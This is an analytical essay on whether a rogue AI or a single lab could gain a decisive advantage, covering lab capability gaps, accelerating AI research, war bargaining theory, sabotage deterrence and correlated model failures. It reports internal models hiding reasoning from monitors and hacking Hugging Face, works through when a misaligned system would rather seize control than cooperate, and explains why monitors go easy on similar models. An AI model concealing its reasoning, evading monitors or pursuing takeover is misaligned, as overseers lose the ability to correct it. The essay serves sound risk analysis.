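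The comparison is imperfect, partly because disease greatly helped the Spaniards. The Aztecs and Incas had also never heard of Europe, whereas people have been arguing about AI takeover for decades. And a rogue AI would start out dependent on machines that its opponents own. But Spain could always send another expedition after a defeat, because nobody in Mexico or Peru could attack it. A rogue AI with hidden copies might have the same advantage, since it could try again after many defeats and its opponents might not survive a single successful attempt.

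## Could one AI developer or system get far enough ahead to defeat the rest?

The leading AI developers are only a few months apart on public tests and constantly copy one another, so a lead may be harder to keep than Cortés's advantage in steel and horses, which nobody in Mexico could copy in time. But public tests leave out the models that companies keep to themselves, and a few months could matter a little or a lot, depending on how fast AI is improving.

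### The gaps on public tests

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its data from May 2026, OpenAI's best public model scored 159, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. The margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, in particular skills.

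Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, publishes its own combined score. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb, used it to calculate, for each open-weight release, how much earlier a closed model had first reached the same score. Stanford University's AI Index compares the best American and Chinese models, and Caixin Global (2026) reported its latest result.

| Comparison | Gap | Date | Source |
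|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | 3 ECI points from first to third | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, overall | 4 months, or 8 ECI points | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, overall | 3.4 months, or 9 points on the Artificial Analysis index | June 2026 | yaroslavvb |
| Open-weight and closed models, computer security | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
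| Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | 2023 to late 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Best Chinese and American models | 2.7 percent in performance | April 2026 | Caixin Global |

A lag in months can make a follower look closer than it is, because it measures the time since a model first reached the follower's level, not how far the leader has advanced since. In June, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that score, but the best closed model by then scored 60.

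Open-weight models are not clearly catching up with closed ones. Epoch AI put their average lag at three months in October 2025, slightly shorter than in 2026. The newsletter Interconnects describes them as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep gaining the ability to do new and more valuable tasks. It expects open models to stay close behind mainly in coding, where training data is plentiful and a computer can check the answers. The longer lag in computer security probably matters more for a balance of power than the overall average, since a rogue system would need those skills early.

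### How capability spreads

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It did not publish its training method. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that rivaled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek published its method, so other developers could copy it.

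A follower has an easier task than a leader because it already knows that an idea works. It can also read published research and hire people who have done the work elsewhere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that talent still moves between leading companies and countries. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI agents at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field.

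Training on a rival's outputs, known as distillation, is another shortcut. The follower sends many questions to the leader's model and trains its own model to give similar answers. This requires only ordinary paid access, and some developers have accused others of doing it. A distilled model may lack skills that the questions didn't cover, but the follower avoids much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers.

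A thief could take the whole model, since its weights are a very large file. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest would reliably stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level two or three and doubt that a few months of quick fixes could raise them to level four or five. A thief would still need enough chips to run the model and enough skill to improve it.

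When a developer releases a model openly, everyone gets it at once. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year earlier or less. A developer's lead over other large developers can therefore be much shorter than the time a whole society needs to adapt.

Catching up can also take much less computing power than leading. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 on the ECI. Less than six months later, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with about an eleventh of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but even if it is moderately wrong, Kimi K2.5 still used much less.

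### What slows the spread

A follower that copies the leader's model but has a tenth as many chips can run only about a tenth as many copies of it, and can do fewer experiments to find the next improvement. Two developers can therefore have equally good models but very unequal power, which is why Barak counts compute.

Secrecy also slows followers. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

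A rival also can't distill a model it can't use. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills also reports that an Anthropic mathematician used one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that some people at both companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Whatever its effect on safety, that would make public tests a poorer guide to who is ahead.

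We don't know how far companies' best internal models are ahead of their public ones. If a company's best internal model is six months ahead of its best public one, and open-weight models are four months behind the public one, then open-weight models are ten months behind the internal one. But if every leading company holds back models of similar strength, the gap among those companies could still be small.

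A developer can also misjudge its own position. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning that its models are automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's models had already crossed that threshold in July, though METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. If people with access to internal data disagree about where a company stands, its rivals are unlikely to know in time to respond.

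### Why months are a poor measure of power

Suppose capability doubles every T months. A lag of L months then leaves the follower behind by a factor of

2^(L/T).

A six-month lead makes a developer's system twice as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every six months, 8 times as capable if it doubles every two months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. These figures are only illustrative, because capability has no agreed unit. A model with twice the index score is not twice as capable, and being 64 times better on some measure might not win a war.

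The lag can also stay fairly short while the leader's advantage grows much larger. Suppose one developer has a six-month lead and doubles its pace, while its rival's pace stays the same. A year later, the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the rival has made one. The gap has grown from six months' worth of progress to eighteen. But the leader passed the rival's present level only nine months ago, so the lag has risen from six months to nine.

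An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence discusses Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have stayed within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. It argues that if AI enormously accelerates AI research, there is a good chance that a company with a few months' lead will soon have a system vastly more powerful than its competitors'.

### The case for a runaway lead

The dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues call it, relies on a feedback loop like the one Yudkowsky described. Once AI systems do most AI research, the developer with the best systems improves them fastest, so its lead grows. According to a pitch deck that Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic told potential investors in 2023 that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. On public tests, followers have so far stayed within months of the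 leaders, but the prediction was partly about the years after 2026.

There is now some evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

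When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled overall progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute half. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total:

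1/2 + (3 × 1/2) = 2.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same compute takes 9 (3²) times as much work. Cotra gave a range of 4 to 9 times, then raised the estimate to about 10, with a lot of uncertainty, because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times.

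If better AI systems keep multiplying researchers' output, the acceleration could compound. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reaches a similar view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Mowshowitz stresses that METR found no clear bottleneck to stop the acceleration, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could still appear.

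METR investigated only Anthropic, so this doesn't show that Anthropic is pulling away from OpenAI or Google, which may be speeding up as well. An earlier speed-up did spread. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improve roughly two to three times as fast as other models, and every leading developer soon had them. But a speed-up that comes from a company's own unreleased models may be harder to copy.

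### The case against

Cotra's calculation can also support a more skeptical view. If doubling the rate of progress takes ten times as much work, doubling it again could take far more. AI may supply that work, but the feedback has to be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty.

Suppose the first doubling of capability takes six months and each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before. Ten doublings, which multiply capability by about a thousand, then take 27 months. If each doubling instead takes 20 percent longer than the one before, ten of them take 13 years. A developer in either case would be using AI to improve AI, but only in the first would it be likely to leave its rivals helpless before they could respond. We can't tell which path AI will follow from a year of data from one company.

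Faster coding may also speed up research less than it seems. In an extreme case raised in the discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, half of a researcher's time goes to work other than coding, and nobody can speed up or skip that work. Even instant coding could then at most double the researcher's output. AI can already help with other parts of research, so the limit is probably less strict in practice, but experiments still take time and chips.

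Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether being first would be enough to defeat the rest. They imagine numbered levels of AI capability, where a system at level 30 might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over rivals at level 15, but not over rivals at level 29. Followers can therefore resist the leader by staying close behind it, which distillation and theft help them do. Diminishing returns to compute and data would also help, by making it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it.

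Physical production is slow, which gives followers more time to catch up. Military strength depends partly on having large numbers of weapons, and robotics has progressed slowly. A developer's software might improve 64-fold in six months, but a chip factory would take years to build, and rivals might match the software before the factory opened. These delays are a good reason to doubt that a developer could win a quick conventional conquest, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could succeed with attacks that need little equipment, such as cyberattacks.

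Nuclear weapons make it particularly hard to dominate a major state. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that an attacker must reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it can accept. Even if a new defense stopped 98 percent of 300 warheads, six would get through. Patell and Guest therefore say it is "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage will be possible, though they accept that a small lead in AI could compound into a much larger one.

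Before the leader got far enough ahead to win, rivals might sabotage its training runs, hack its data centers, or even bomb them. That could slow the leader down, but rivals would need to know which data centers mattered and when to attack. They could also start a war over an advantage that was never technically possible, because governments act on what they believe about a rival's AI.

The leader may also decide to slow down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that, while METR was still collecting data, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. But METR's finding of a doubled pace covers the same period, so these intentions had not prevented the acceleration.

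### A developer's lead and a system's lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that very fast progress makes a developer more likely to lose control of its own systems. If that happens, neither the developer nor its government gains a decisive strategic advantage. This gives states a reason not to race, but it doesn't reassure everyone else, because the AI system could gain the advantage instead.

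If the system stays obedient, whoever gives it orders has the lead. The essay on Planned Obsolescence describes a government whose police and army depend on one company's AI for protection, perhaps because only that AI can stop attacks by other copies of itself. If the company had trained the AI to be loyal to the chief executive, the government would in effect be relying on foreign agents. The company could also keep the system to itself and use it to develop weapons. The government could still seize the data centers, but only while it could act without the company's permission.

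A rogue system inside the same company would start in a weaker position. It would have the leading model's abilities, but it would not automatically have the company's chips, money or legal rights. Copies of the same model on the company's other computers would outmatch it if they stayed loyal.

Outsiders would have trouble helping because the secrecy that keeps rivals from copying a model also keeps them from preparing for it. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. Mills also says unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download.

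One possible protection is to keep several companies at the same level, so that nobody has to trust a single one. Planned Obsolescence considers this but notes that it would be hard to arrange precisely. A tighter race would also leave each company less time to make its systems safe, which could make it more likely that a system goes rogue.

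## Would a world with several AI powers stay that way?

Several AI powers could start out roughly equal and still end up under one of them. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Part of his case is that people have organized themselves at higher and higher levels, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now regional alliances, and the next step could be a single order for everyone. But this trend has had large reversals. The colonial empires broke up in the twentieth century, and the United Nations has grown from 51 member states to 193.

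Bostrom also suggests that a singleton might last forever once it formed, because good enough surveillance could prevent any challenge from within. If so, the first singleton to form would permanently end a divided world. If the chance of one forming were 1 percent every year, the chance over a century would be 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The yearly chance could fall, however. Bostrom mentions cryptography as a technology that may make strong central control harder.

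One power could conquer the others, or outgrow them until they hardly matter. The powers could also merge voluntarily or set up a common authority by treaty. Bostrom thinks a catastrophe could make people more willing to unite, as two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Such a unified world order, which he calls a singleton, wouldn't need a government. He imagines a moral code whose followers favor one another, so that once enough people follow it, everyone else has a selfish reason to join.

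### Growing apart

Suppose two powers have equal economies, but one grows by 20 percent a year and the other by 10. After ten years they have about 70 and 30 percent of their combined output, and after thirty years 93 and 7. By then the slower power is 17 times as rich as it was at the start, so its people might not notice a problem until it was too weak to resist the faster one.

Such a difference in growth rates would normally shrink as the slower economy copied the faster one. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains why it might widen instead. If AI systems and robots do all the work, an economy can spend its output on building more of them, which produce more output, so growth keeps speeding up. A larger economy then grows faster because it is larger. Suppose growth rates are proportional to size, and one economy is twice as large as another, so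 that it initially grows at 10 percent a year while the smaller grows at 5. The larger economy is 3 times as large after five years and 11 times as large after nine. This model gives the larger economy infinite output in year ten, so it can hold only for a while. Forethought also notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

Trade makes it harder for one country to pull far ahead of the others, because the countries it leaves behind can grow together as a bloc. Forethought therefore thinks a country would need to produce more than half of world output before it could pull ahead. The United States produces about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. (A 25 percent share can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to the rest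 of the world's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73 percent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Forethought finds the spread of technology a more serious obstacle. American AI systems would need factories, materials and workers, most of which are abroad. They might tell German workers how to build better robots, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology to itself. Such an effort would most likely come from a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends the current export controls on AI chips.

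A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects much less technology to leak out, because once AI systems do all the research, no human researchers will know the secrets and no human spies can join the team. Even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone else, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Those are big assumptions, since a small country would have to import much of what it needed to build robots. Forethought's analysis also leaves out military intervention.

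A single company would have a harder time overtaking the rest of the world. In Forethought's example, a company with $1 trillion of factories and machines would have to double them every month for nine months to overtake the $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. Forethought had estimated a doubling time of about a year. At that rate, the same growth would take almost nine years, but Forethought now considers faster doubling more plausible.

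A country could make even a temporary lead permanent by claiming the sun's energy in space. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead would stay ahead even after others had copied all its technology.

### Why rivals fight when a deal would be cheaper

A power that is falling behind may decide to fight while it still can. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why it would not make a deal instead, since war destroys things that both sides could have kept. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 in total. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would do c_A of damage to A and c_B to B. A then prefers any share above p − c_A to fighting, and B prefers to let A have any share below p + c_B. If the odds are even and each side would suffer 0.1 of damage, both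 would do better with any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 than with war.

This room for a deal can disappear when the sides don't know each other's strength. If A and B each think they have a 70 percent chance of winning, each values war at 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and won't accept less. Together they demand at least 1.2, so no split satisfies both.

They could avoid the mistake by telling each other how strong they are, but each has a reason to exaggerate, and revealing the truth may give away an advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians underestimated Japan's army and navy. Japan couldn't correct them just by announcing how good its forces were, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. An AI power that relied on secret flaws in a rival's software would have the same problem, because the rival could repair any flaw it was shown.

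An expected shift in power can cause war even if both sides know exactly how strong they are. Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 every year for ten years. A war costs each of them 1 and gives the winner all the remaining prizes. Their chances are even this year, but from next year A will have a 90 percent chance of winning. If B fights now, it can expect

(0.5 × 10) − 1 = 4.

If B waits, A can offer it at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. From next year B could expect only (0.1 × 9) − 1 = −0.1 from a war, so A would no longer have to give it anything. B therefore attacks now. An even split for ten years would have given each of them 5, and A would gladly promise it, but nothing would make A keep the promise later. Fearon points out that B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once A was stronger, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

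An advantage in striking first is dangerous for a similar reason. A surprise cyberattack on a rival's data centers might give such an advantage. If each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, no split is secure when attacking rather than defending raises a side's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone often cause wars, since the European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons until July 1914, but he thinks they leave less room for a deal when there are other problems. Powell (2006) argues that a large, rapid shift in power underlies both first-strike advantages and preventive wars.

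AI could make both hidden strength and rapid shifts more common. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to a conflict between people and AI systems of roughly equal power. Neither side can work out its chance of winning a war from a score on a multiple-choice test, and there have been no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. New abilities can also appear suddenly as developers train larger models. These points would also apply to two countries armed with AI.

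Goldstein adds that some deals would shift power. If people compromised with an AI system by letting it improve itself a little, the system would be stronger in the next negotiation. He compares this with the Golan Heights, where holding the high ground gave either side a military advantage. He also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies have sometimes spared cities or stopped at a coastline because each side expected the other to do the same, but an AI system may have no cities or territory of its own to spare.

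The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* considers the shift in power more dangerous than the secrecy. It estimates that if only one country developed superintelligence, the chance of that country gaining a decisive strategic advantage would be more than half. No other country could then punish it for breaking its promises. The essay suggests building AI systems that refuse to help their own country subdue others. That could restore some room for a deal, but only if rivals could verify that the systems would refuse.

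### Does trade beat conquest?

Barnett relies on the same cost of war when he argues that even an AI able to win would usually do better by trading. He adds that human weakness protects people as well as endangering them, because a very powerful AI would gain little safety by defeating people who were no threat to it.

Fearon's model only partly supports Barnett. If an AI power has a 99 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would lose it the equivalent of 1 percent of what is at stake, it will prefer a deal only if it gets at least 98 percent. The model therefore predicts peace between very unequal powers, but not good terms for the weaker one. Goldstein thinks the model stops being useful when powers are this unequal, since people who step on anthills don't negotiate with the ants.

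Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when a misaligned system would rather seize control than cooperate. The system earns 1 unit of reward per step and values each later step 1 percent less than the one before. If people have a 1 percent chance of shutting it down at every step, cooperation is worth about 50 units. Seizing control is worth 99 units minus whatever the system loses in the fight, so it fights if it would lose less than about 49 units.

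But Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds. If a failed attempt left the system with nothing, a takeover would be worth trying only with at least a 51 percent chance of success, even if it had no other downside. Capable rivals would make success less likely. People could also make cooperation more attractive. If legal protection cut the risk of shutdown to 0.1 percent per step, cooperation would be worth about 91 units, and the system would need a 92 percent chance of success. This supports Barnett's case for giving AI systems some legal rights, but only if those systems calculate this way.

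### Merging into one

AI systems might end their rivalry by agreeing on a joint goal. Suppose one system wants paperclips, another wants staples, and each expects a war to leave it with 40 percent of the world's resources. They could instead build a new system that spends half of all resources on each product, and hand everything over to it. Each goal would then get more than either system expects from war. If one system were stronger, the joint goal could give its product more weight. Neither original system could later break the agreement, because neither would have any power left.

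Before handing anything over, each system would have to check that the new one had the agreed goal and no hidden loyalty to the other side. Researchers cannot yet do this reliably for any large model. Each system would also have to make sure its rival hadn't kept secret copies or chips.

Special hardware might help with some of this. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose AI chips with an added processor that can prove what the chip has done and restrict what it will do. Blocs that distrust each other could each supply one of these processors, and the device would lock if the processors disagreed. Inspectors would also take some finished devices apart. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 0.1 percent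 chance if there were just one. Aarne and Petrie add other layers of protection because one compromised device might be enough to smuggle out a powerful model.

Governments could use the same chips to enforce a treaty. If members could only check one another, they might preserve a balance among several powers. If a common authority could switch off any member's chips, the treaty would bring the world closer to a singleton.

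Barnett expects the ability to coordinate to grow gradually. He also thinks people will probably hand over control of the world while AI systems coordinate only modestly better than people do, and he would leave the problem of perfect coordination to our smarter descendants. But a gradual improvement in verification could lead to a sudden merger. In the paperclip example, an honest merger is worth 50 and war is worth 40. If being cheated is worth nothing, a system that expects war should merge once it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival is honest. Raising its confidence from 75 to 85 percent would change its decision, even though the improvement would look like ordinary progress. Systems that could already keep the peace would have less reason to merge, since they would gain only the resources they had used to guard against each other.

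### Threatening sabotage

Rivals might also keep anyone from pulling ahead by threatening to sabotage the leader's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In Fearon's model, sabotage would slow the shift in power, so the weaker side would have less reason to start a war.

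"Superintelligence Strategy" describes increasingly severe actions a state could take against a rival's AI development. The state would start by spying on the rival's developers. It could then secretly interfere with training or make chips fail more often, and later launch open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply. If that failed, it might bomb these sites, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

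Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position. A state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether the rival controls it or loses control of it. Data centers above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles, and underground ones take three to five times as long to build. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues propose placing data centers far from cities, making the escalation ladder clear in advance, and using AI inspectors that could check a facility without revealing its secrets.

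Critics doubt that anyone could say when to attack. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at fully automated AI research. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replies that AI takes over research gradually, so a country could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Once it got there, there might be little time to respond. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, answers that unclear lines can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would.

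A rival's progress is also difficult to observe. Satellites can show the size of a data center but not which algorithms it runs. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that Hendrycks and colleagues underestimate this difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

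Sabotage may only delay a project, because developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the damage. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. In war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other, but both kept advancing, though more slowly.

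If sabotage can't stop a project, a state may have to threaten something worse. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the basic threat isn't credible without nuclear weapons. Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that victims would struggle to identify the attacker. They might mistake an ordinary training failure for an attack and retaliate against an innocent country.

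Supporters of deterrence reply that the alternative is to let one country try to gain total power. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* describes the threat of sabotage as self-defense and predicts that attitudes toward it will change, as they did toward mutual assured destruction.

Delaney estimates the chance that such threats will work, taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, there is a 60 percent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Together these give

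0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent.

These are one person's rough guesses, but on these numbers it would be unwise to rely on sabotage to preserve a balance.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the building of very large data centers, which are easier to see and to stop. This would also delay many useful kinds of AI. Even then, the threat of sabotage would do little against a rogue system with copies on rented servers in many countries, because there would be no single project to target and no government to deter.

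## Would AI systems trained in similar ways fail together?

Other AI systems would have to hunt down a rogue that had spread across rented servers, and they might share the flaw that made it go rogue. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, raised this as an objection to relying on a balance of power. People vary enormously, but AI companies use broadly the same techniques to train and align their systems, and Amodei warns that these techniques "may fail in a correlated way." Because training is so expensive, all systems might even descend from a handful of base models, the general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular uses. (Amodei also worries that a few rogues could exploit fields where attack is cheap, but that doesn't depend on correlation.)

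### What a shared flaw does to the majority

Suppose ten companies each run a system that has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned, and the balance collapses if six or more of the ten are. If the chances are independent, the probability of collapse is

Σ (from k = 6 to 10) C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00015,

or about one in 7,000. C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k systems fail.

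Now suppose that half of each system's risk comes from a flaw in a training method that all ten companies use. There is a 5 percent chance that the method has the flaw, in which case every system is misaligned. Otherwise each system fails independently with a probability of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3 percent, so its total risk is still 10 percent. The probability that six or more fail is now about 5 percent, over 300 times higher than if all failures were independent.

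Adding more systems hardly helps if they share the flaw. With a hundred systems, the chance that most of them fail is still 5 percent, whereas it would be practically zero if they failed independently. Testing one company's system also can't show whether the flaw is shared, because each system is equally likely to fail either way.

This example assumes the worst case, in which the flaw affects all ten systems. A flaw that affected only four would not cause a collapse unless at least two of the others also failed. So we need to know how much AI systems have in common.

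### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have mostly studied this by comparing models' wrong answers on tests. They first have to correct for chance. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), even if they have nothing in common. Two models that are right half the time will match on only 50 percent. Raw agreement therefore rises with accuracy alone. A standard correction is

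(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models with 90 percent accuracy match on 91 percent of questions, they score (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Independent models would score 0, and models that always succeed and fail together would score 1.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure. They counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement and used the probability each model gave to every option instead of just its top choice. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar mistakes, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

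Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

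These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are tempting enough that even unrelated models would choose them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allows for this by using the other models in the study to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. The study tested 38 models on ten families of benchmarks, with five attempts at each question. Pairs of models still failed together more often than chance would predict, but the excess was modest, at about 9 to 17 percent of the largest possible, depending on how different the two models were.

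Correlation also limits how much a group of models can add to a single one. If n equally noisy estimates have errors with an average correlation of r, averaging them reduces the noise only as much as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent estimates would. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different small models on rough numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.59. Thirty models were therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones, and no number of such models could be worth more than 1.7.

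Large models can be just as alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, asking all three models is like asking 1.2 independent forecasters. But the correlation depends heavily on the task. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), different models judging other models' answers had an average error correlation of only 0.24, which would make ten judges worth about three independent ones.

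Models also give similar answers to requests that have no wrong answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave open-ended requests to more than 70 models. Answers from different models averaged between 71 and 82 percent on a measure of similarity in meaning. When asked to describe some iPhone cases, two models from different companies both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our." When asked for a metaphor about time, most models chose a river.

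In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to be very different. Even answers that express different ideas often score above 80 percent if they respond to the same request. But the answers Jiang and colleagues collected did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. In new data from 15 models, 80.5 percent of the answers about time still mentioned a river. Neither group collected answers from people for comparison, so we can't tell whether the models are unusually repetitive.

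Similar mistakes are a particular problem for defender AI, which has to judge what other systems do. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model correct 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model correct 67 percent of the time, though the Llama model was clearly better on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. A monitor could be most lenient toward a rogue system that resembles it.

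### Where the resemblance comes from

AI systems would share some failures even if their developers shared nothing, because some cases are hard for everyone. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Suppose one AI system writes software and another checks it, each with a 10 percent failure rate. If their failures are independent, a flaw gets past the checker in 1 percent of cases. If each instead fails half the time on the hardest fifth of cases and never on the rest, a flaw gets through in 5 percent of cases (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5).

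Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that shared training makes this worse, because the checker will tend to treat the writer's habitual mistakes as normal. Training data is one common source of such mistakes, since developers all use much the same public text and code. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models, which found security flaws in at least 62 percent of the programs and broadly the same errors from every model. Because of this overlap in training data, an attacker who plants misleading text on popular websites might also influence several companies' models at once.

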